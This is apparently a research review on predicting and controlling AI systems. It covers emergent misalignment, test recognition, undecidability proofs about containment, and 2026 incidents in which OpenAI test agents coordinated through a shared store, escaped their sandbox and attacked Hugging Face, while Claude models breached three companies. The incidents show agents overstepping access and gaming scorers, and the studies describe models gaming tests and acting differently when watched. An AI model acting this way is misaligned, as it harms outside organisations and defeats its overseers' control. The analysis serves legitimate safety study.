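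The 63 percent figure also assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be when people run many copies of one model. Suppose a million copies each do one task a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at it. If their failures are independent, there will be one failure a day on average, and the chance of more than five in a day is below one in a thousand. But suppose instead that the copies fail only on some unusual input, and that each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all meet it. The average is still one failure a day, but almost every day has none, and on the day the input appears, all million copies fail. That many failures at once could be a catastrophe, even though people can usually cope with one a day.

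### Training that changes more than developers intend

Predictions from a model's past behaviour may fail when its developers train it further. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But it also began to give disturbing answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

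Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, say for teaching. They therefore suspect that the intention the examples suggest matters, as well as the code itself. Training on lists of numbers that often included 666 and 911 also made a model misaligned, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions might miss most of the problem.

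Later work has made emergent misalignment less mysterious, but the findings don't all agree. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and was more severe in larger models. In most cases developers could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep over 90 percent of the improvement in the intended task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from experiments with a Qwen model that stopping early would not be a simple solution.

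Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue that the usual misalignment rates depend heavily on a few questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for a bad answer. They tested 8 models after training them on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Developers could therefore correctly forecast that a model will be "10 percent misaligned" and still not know whether to worry about flattery or sabotage.

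Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict specific kinds of misbehaviour before training. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would noticeably increase one of 16 faults, such as deception. Forecasters can be scored by how often they rate a case where the fault increased as more likely to show an increase than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

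Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues scored 0.80 by having a model read the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined those ratings with how common the fault was and how prone the model had been to it before. They developed the formula on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, as developers would need to do in practice. On a set of cases where half showed an increase, the formula was right about 70 percent of the time.

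This is progress on something that surprised the researchers who discovered it, but a developer who relied on the forecasts would still be wrong in about three cases out of ten. Chen and colleagues also used only small datasets and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Models usually did better on those questions after the training examples flagged by the method were removed, but it wasn't clear that the models behaved better in longer conversations.

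People who read the training data may also miss the problem. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model made misaligned by training on insecure code produced lists of numbers. The researchers removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations. The remaining lists would have looked harmless to a reader, yet training on them could still make another model misaligned.

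In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it processed test questions before extra training. They found that this activity could help predict how misaligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the training.

### Groups of agents

People who can predict one AI system may still be unable to predict many of them together. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of AI agents play a simple game. Two agents at a time chose letters from a list, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, and so did groups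 of up to 200.

The groups favoured some letters even when the individual agents didn't. In one test, agents running on Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M. They chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, which is consistent with having no preference. By their third game they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same history when Q and M were swapped. Most groups then settled on M. Someone who tested only new agents would have found no bias and predicted the wrong odds for the group.

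Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the group's less popular letter, to see how many it took to change everyone's choice. It took between 2 and 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letters, though one group abandoned its letter without any such agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent, which would have been a poor prediction for most of these groups.

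These were older models playing a game with nothing at stake, so the numbers probably won't carry over to agents that trade shares or write software. But the experiment does show why testing systems separately isn't enough. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still test today's systems separately, although those systems will soon interact with one another.

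Researchers can put the same AI agent in thousands of situations and record what it does, whereas they usually have to guess how a person would respond. In this respect, groups of AI agents are easier to study than groups of people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that recent studies have used such measurements to predict what whole groups will do. In the letter game, researchers also could see the bias once they recorded how agents responded to each possible history.

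But small chance differences early on may send identical groups in different directions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tests for this in 13 models by repeatedly starting the same group. It also describes earlier work in which agents gave up correct answers after a discussion, and in which groups got stuck in a state that went against their members' own preferences. Majority voting reduced the erratic system's errors only because the runs were independent. If three agents can see each other's answers, one agent's confident mistake may spread to the other two.

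### Tests that a model recognises

Nearly all these predictions assume that a system will behave in use as it did in tests, which may be false if the system can recognise a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its developers will see misbehaviour in 2 percent of all tests. If the next version recognises 99 percent, they will see it in only 0.1 percent. The model will look 20 times safer, even though it still misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks.

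Current models are quite good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked them which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each did better than the same company's older ones. *EvalDetectBench* measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they change their behaviour as a result.

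Some AI models appear to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety questions by altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that suspected it was taking a particular test, found the answer key and used it. It also discusses OpenAI's attempt to train models not to act covertly, which reduced covert behaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

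Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges when it gives similar figures for its own model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker in its answers when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. Researchers can use such a model to check whether their detection methods catch a known case.

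More realistic tests also help. When Williams and colleagues tested models with real conversations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But developers can only replay situations that have already occurred. Nobody has records of a model's first week in charge of a power grid, so developers would have to invent a test, and the model might recognise it. Predictions are therefore likely to be least reliable when people first give a system the power to do serious harm.

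## Whether proofs rule out control

An AI system that recognises tests may pass them all and still do harm, so it would be better to prove that the system is safe. Several researchers argue that mathematics makes such a proof impossible. Most of their arguments depend on the discovery in the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish running.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

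A program that adds two numbers obviously finishes, and one that counts upwards forever obviously doesn't. Other programs are harder to classify. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a question mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop the next day.

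The halting problem is to find a general method that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether the program will finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no such method. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written the method as a program called Checker.
2. Use Checker to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and has Checker work out whether that program would finish if it were given its own text as input.
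3. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker's answer is that Contrary will finish, it runs forever, and if the answer is that it won't, it stops. Checker is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result to every question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no general method can tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

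Whether an AI system always gives acceptable answers is a question about its outputs, so by Rice's theorem, no general method can answer it for every possible system.

### Why no program can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove a similar result about harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). For any program, they write a second one that runs the first and then does something harmful if the first finishes.

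For instance, the new program might search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and, on finding one, open the floodgates of a dam above a town. It will flood the town only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm detector would have to settle the conjecture. Any other program could replace the search, so a perfect harm detector could determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The argument assumes that the search itself is harmless, because it has no access to the outside world until it ends.

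Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but they define containment very strictly. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would harm humans *and* lets it act whenever it wouldn't. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent all harm from it but fail this test, because it would also prevent harmless actions. In the version published in 2021, they say that "total containment" is impossible, which describes their result better.

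### An order that nobody can carry out

Yampolskiy presents an argument based on the order "Disobey!", which an AI can obey only by disobeying. The argument doesn't need the halting problem. He models it on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. He distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that are merely impossible, such as an order to draw a four-sided triangle, because trying to obey "Disobey!" itself violates the order.

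An AI that can't follow the order "Disobey!" may still follow "Stop", "Undo that" and "Show me what you did", just as the liar paradox doesn't stop anyone from finding out whether "It is raining" is false. Its makers could program it to report when an order contradicts itself and wait for another one.

Ordinary instructions can conflict too. Someone might tell an assistant to answer every question truthfully and to keep a birthday party secret, and notice the problem only when the guest of honour asks what is planned for Saturday. Such conflicts are a good reason to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority, but they don't show that people can't control the assistant.

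Yampolskiy also wants to show that none of his four types of control gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. For delegated control, in which the AI acts without waiting for orders, he argues that an AI carrying out the wishes of a wiser, improved humanity would be serving those people instead of us. This is a serious objection, but it isn't the same sort of proof as before. It concerns whose wishes should count, which no theorem can settle. He also accepts that a system balancing control against autonomy could be very beneficial and only slightly risky.

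### Checking one program instead of all of them

Turing's proof concerns every possible program, but the developers of an AI system need to check only their own. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program has a particular property.

People can answer such questions one at a time, even in an example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard they are. Mathematicians study very simple imaginary computers to see how much each can write before it stops. Among those with five internal states, the record is 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. By 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians had settled every remaining case, although no method works for machines of every size.

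However, a single program can be as hard to check as all programs if it can run any other program it is given. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could do this, and AI agents that write and run code already can. No general method can determine, for every possible input, whether such an agent will do harm.

Web browsers are in the same position, because they run whatever programs a web page contains. Browser makers limit what those programs can reach and let the user stop one that takes too long, so the user doesn't need to know whether it would ever have finished. The limits also prevent web pages from doing some things their designers might like, such as freely reading the files on a visitor's computer. The protection works only if the browser has no flaw that lets a program past the limits.

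### Rejecting whatever cannot be verified

A safety inspector at the dam could avoid having to settle Goldbach's conjecture by banning every program that contains a command to open the floodgates. The ban would block any program that floods the town by opening them, but it would also block a useful program that opens them slightly after heavy rain to stop the dam from overflowing.

Every checker that never approves a harmful program also fails to approve some safe ones. Suppose a checker eventually approved every safe program and never approved a harmful one. To find out whether a program finishes, you could add a harmful action to the end of it and submit the combination to the checker while running the original program. Eventually, either the program would finish or the checker would approve the combination. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker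 can exist. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper about deciding what AI agents may do, expresses the same limit.

Rejecting some safe programs matters little if they are contrived, such as programs that search for counterexamples to famous conjectures. But if the checker rejects most of the useful things an AI could do, people will be tempted to stop using it.

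*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate for how sensitive a system's internal representation of a text is to edits. The certificate is valid only when a certain mathematical condition holds, which it did for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short queries designed to cause trouble. For the other short queries, operators would have to refuse to answer or do without the guarantee.

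### Building systems from parts already proved safe

Developers can also design a system so that it is easy to prove things about, instead of training it first and attempting a proof later. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can verify every possible AI. But they point out that a system will have a given property if developers build it from parts that have that property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way.

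Suppose an AI decides how much insulin a pump gives a patient. A simple part between the AI and the pump passes on any dose up to a fixed limit and reduces larger doses to that limit. Engineers can then prove that no dose will exceed the limit, without knowing how the AI chooses doses.

Melo and colleagues generalise this with a "judge", a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects the AI's output, the system instead gives a prepared output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that the system's final output always passes the check, but the system may be less useful, and its safety depends on whether the check is correct.

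The AI also has to produce an output for the judge to examine, so Melo and colleagues want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always ends, but an agent that keeps calling the network may go on indefinitely. Repetition can also be dangerous. If the insulin limit applies only to single doses, the AI could give a permitted dose every minute until the patient died, so the engineers would need to limit the daily total too.

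Making systems stop rules out an agent meant to run a power station for years, unless people restart it regularly. Stopping means that someone could in principle check a system by trying every input, but it doesn't make the system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

Trying every input is usually hopeless in practice. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text, has 2^1,000 possible values, which is roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Cleverer methods can avoid trying them all, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several proofs that these methods also have limits. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verification is harder still for some transformers, the type of network behind language models. Großmann notes that these results concern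 the worst cases, so they don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Assumptions about the outside world

A proof about the insulin pump covers only what the engineers included in it. They had to assume that the pump delivers the dose it is told to, that nobody gives the patient a separate injection, and that the limit is right for this patient. If she hasn't eaten, a permitted dose could kill her. Even the prepared output may be dangerous, because a pump that gives nothing whenever a request is doubtful could leave her without insulin she needs.

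In a general-purpose system, the judge would need far more information about the world. A request for a chemical recipe may be harmless from one person and part of a murder plot from another. Großmann also cites a proof that some language models could have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

A judge that looks only at outputs also misses what the system does while producing them. Fox imagines a machine that writes a secret into its memory, where anyone able to watch the memory could read it, then erases it and gives a harmless answer. Another machine might give all the same answers without writing the secret down, so whether a machine is contained depends partly on how it works. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containment, and that it may still be possible to decide whether any given machine is contained.

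There is little reason to hope that containment is decidable. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof doesn't rely on Rice's theorem, and a similar proof seems to work for secrets, using a program that runs another program and leaks a secret if that other program finishes. Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because people playing the role of a confined AI have talked their human guards into letting them out.

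A safety proof also doesn't cover what other people do with the program. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that nobody can keep all advanced AI under control, because someone could take a program that its makers had proved safe, remove the safeguards and distribute the result. The original proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the altered copy.

### A 2026 argument about systems that change

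In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita tries to show that these approaches can't produce verified general AI. He argues that no method of verifying such a system can have all three of these properties: never approving an unsafe system, approving every safe one, and finishing in a reasonable time.

Melo and colleagues rely on systems being finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle verify any single finite system by exhaustive search. But the search might take impossibly long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions by his estimate, too many for any computer to examine. He adds that no method can establish that a safety property holds in all of the infinitely many finite systems, which follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

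This doesn't matter much for a system that stays the same, since its developers don't need to know about every other system. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that rewrites its own program might turn into any of them. His case against building safe systems from finite parts therefore depends mainly on what he can prove about systems that change.

He considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for some rules, no general method can tell, for every program, whether the change leaves its status as safe or unsafe the same. The theorem requires the rule to turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to a rule that always preserves safety, such as one that lets the insulin system rewrite its AI but never the part that limits the dose. Gumbau Mezquita agrees, and says that such a restriction takes away some of the system's capacity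 for self-improvement.

He also draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody can work out in advance whether a system *already known to be safe* will still be safe after its next change. This doesn't follow from his theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every possible question, and the change makes it ignore every question but one. Anyone who knows that a program is safe therefore knows that the change will make it unsafe. But nobody can always work out whether the program was safe to begin with.

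Suppose a harmless program can replace itself with one that runs some other program and then opens a dam's floodgates. No general method can tell which of these replacements are safe, because that would require solving the halting problem. But developers could still reject any replacement they couldn't verify.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any checker that only looks at a system's answers to a finite list of tests can be fooled. His proof constructs a system that behaves well on the list and badly on everything else. This is a good argument against relying on a known set of tests, but someone who could read the system's program would see the trick. Reading a program can also establish facts about infinitely many inputs. For example, a program that doubles whole numbers will never produce an odd number, and we can know this without testing them all. But current AI models consist of billions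 of numbers that people can't yet read in this way.

He makes a similar argument about using one AI to supervise another. A weak supervisor would miss things, and one strong enough to notice everything would itself need a supervisor, and so on forever. But a supervisor need not be as capable as the system it supervises if that system has to justify its actions. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a simple program can likewise check a proof that only a very capable system could have found.

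Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. It can't take a safe action if the proof is too long to check, and if it changes its own program, it must stop and wait for a new verification. He treats these delays and restrictions as sacrifices required for certainty. He therefore doesn't rule out verified AI, but shows that it will be slower or less general than AI without such restrictions, which may matter a great deal if developers are competing.

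### Control without a guarantee

The theorems show that no method can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones, and that a checker that never approves a harmful program will fail to approve some harmless ones. They don't show that any particular AI system is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that how a given system will behave is an empirical question.

The theorems suggest, but don't prove, that people won't be able to control a superintelligence. To reach that conclusion, Alfonseca and colleagues also have to argue that restricted programs would be useless for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right about some of these problems, but a restricted program could still help design a vaccine.

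*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the work of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But even if some of their behaviour is undecidable, that behaviour need not be common or important. A laptop can run programs whose behaviour nobody can work out in advance, yet its owner can safely predict that it will switch off when the battery is empty.

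Control requires people to achieve their goals reliably, and they often do so without a proof. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, people run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee of absolute safety. A bank doesn't need to prove that its software will never make a mistake if it can find and reverse mistaken payments. Someone who can stop an AI agent after an hour doesn't need to know whether it would ever stop by itself. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), similarly argues that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

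This sort of control works only if people notice a problem in time, can still stop the system and can repair the damage. If a single failure could kill everyone, the lack of a guarantee is much more serious, which is why Yampolskiy insists on one. But the theorems don't show how likely such a failure is, or whether an AI would let people stop it.

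## What experiments and incidents show about loss of control

No theorem settles whether people could stop a harmful AI system, so researchers have looked for evidence in experiments. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies, covering models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". There is also evidence from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of newer AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

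### What the laboratory studies support

Uuk and colleagues looked for eight properties that might help a system escape control. Four are roughly abilities: acting independently on complex goals, copying itself to other machines, persuading people and understanding its own situation. The others are closer to tendencies: pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, reward hacking, preserving itself and deceiving people strategically.

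They then asked how far each study could be trusted. Suppose an experiment finds that a model lies to its operator to avoid retraining. A reader should ask three questions about it:

- Does the experiment measure deception, or is the model repeating a kind of story that is common in its training data? (construct validity)
- Does it cover deception in general, or only one sort of lie? (content validity)
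- Would the model also lie in ordinary use, outside the artificial situation that the researchers set up? (external validity)

Three of the reviewers rated every study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with a serious fault on any of the three questions counted as "speculative", regardless of its findings. If the doubts about a study were mostly minor, it could support rating a property weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Only a mostly sound study could support a rating of highly plausible or highly implausible.

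Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments of studies. They called self-copying speculative because the two studies of it conflicted. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible because the soundest study found evidence against it.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A blurred X-ray is weak evidence of a fracture, but the blur doesn't make a fracture less likely. None of the 19 studies had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly achieve it for the most dangerous properties. Releasing a model onto the internet to see whether it can spread, for example, would be irresponsible. The review is also biased toward evidence of danger, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their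 influence, and striking findings attract more attention than null results.

Some of the verdicts may already be out of date, especially the one on situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them more often. They also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

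The review can't settle whether unpredictable AI is inherently dangerous, because Uuk and colleagues deliberately left out systems that are merely unpredictable. They considered only systems that seek power, gathering resources and resisting interference because this helps with almost any goal. They also left out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them. They count control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, a much lower threshold than the Safety Report's.

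### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without direct access to the internet and meant to keep them from communicating with one another, but the agents could all install software from the same internal store.

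Agents had begun misusing this store two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 8 needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet and tried to reach them through the store, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents had used the shared information to get onto the internet.

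Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. The agents later put so much traffic through the store that it failed on July 4. OpenAI found that something had gained administrator access to the store. The company rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

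Agents had a new message board by the next day. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

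The main board began when an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had joined. They divided up the work, developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps, and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents running out of time volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others.

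Sharing can turn a rare discovery into a common one. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a working password. If 1,200 agents work separately, about one will have a password. If they share everything, there is about a 70 percent chance that all of them will have one. In the actual attack, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day it found a way into the company's systems. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in.

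### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out what their flags would be without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, and many attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

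OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they mainly sought information about the scorer. The two motives overlapped: when METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time, the classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

None of this suggests hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

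A few agents showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. However, such objections seldom changed what the agents did. METR searched about 1,300 records and found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

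These findings about motives are less certain than the number of agents. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. OpenAI also set the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

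### The damage, and how the attack ended

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of its systems, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts and computers belonging to customers of two other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

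Safeguards on other AI models hindered the clean-up. Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct about 17,600 events, but commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company used a Chinese model on its own computers instead.

Most of the attackers stopped before anyone had identified them. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. It announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, still not knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the announcement).

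OpenAI discovered its role only after agents attacked its internal systems and set off an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack and stopped the tests. It also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

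### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026).

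A configuration error had given the agents in this case access to the internet, so they didn't have to break out, as bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports. Their task was to attack fictional targets, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

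The first breach was in April, but Anthropic did not start its review until July 23, and it told the affected organisations on July 27 (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). Two of the three hadn't noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Without the attack on Hugging Face, those two might not have found out until much later.

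### What caused the breaches

Anthropic's breaches resulted from both human error and the models' ability to hack. They would not have happened if the test had been set up correctly, but the same error would have done little harm with a model that couldn't hack.

Ability mattered even more at OpenAI, where agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws. The agent with the spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet in early May but lacked the means. Less than three weeks later, other agents also tried and succeeded with the help of the message board.

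That tendency came at least partly from training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time there. Such behaviour became more common as one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack progressed.

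OpenAI's written instructions were clear enough. It told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. But the agents had learned in earlier training that breaking the rules could be rewarded, and many of them now had a task they couldn't complete within the rules. They were trying to pass the test, which was not quite the goal OpenAI had written down.

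Unpredictability only partly explains the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July. Nobody foresaw the attack, or that the agents would carry it out because of a mistake about a scorer. But in May, agents had already left one another messages, got onto the internet without permission and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI could have seen that restarting the tests was risky without predicting each step.

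The attack supports Yampolskiy's point that patching can't remove every possible failure. OpenAI closed the routes it had found on July 5 and 6, but agents got back on the internet through another route on July 8.

Some evidence also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known methods would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software used in its public products. But these are the company's own estimates, made when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough in a population that shares its discoveries, since it would reduce 700 attackers to seven, which could still find a way in. Better alerts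 also don't help if the people who receive them let the test continue, as they did on June 27.

The agents in these cases could do harm because they were good at hacking, had learned to get around limits and could reach other people's computers. This counts against the idea that unpredictability and lack of control are dangerous by themselves. But the need for all these conditions offers little reassurance, because a well-funded developer let them occur together for days without noticing.

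### Whether control was lost or interrupted

The attack did not meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, and did so soon after realising what was happening. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its systems and Hugging Face had to repair its own, but both recovered.

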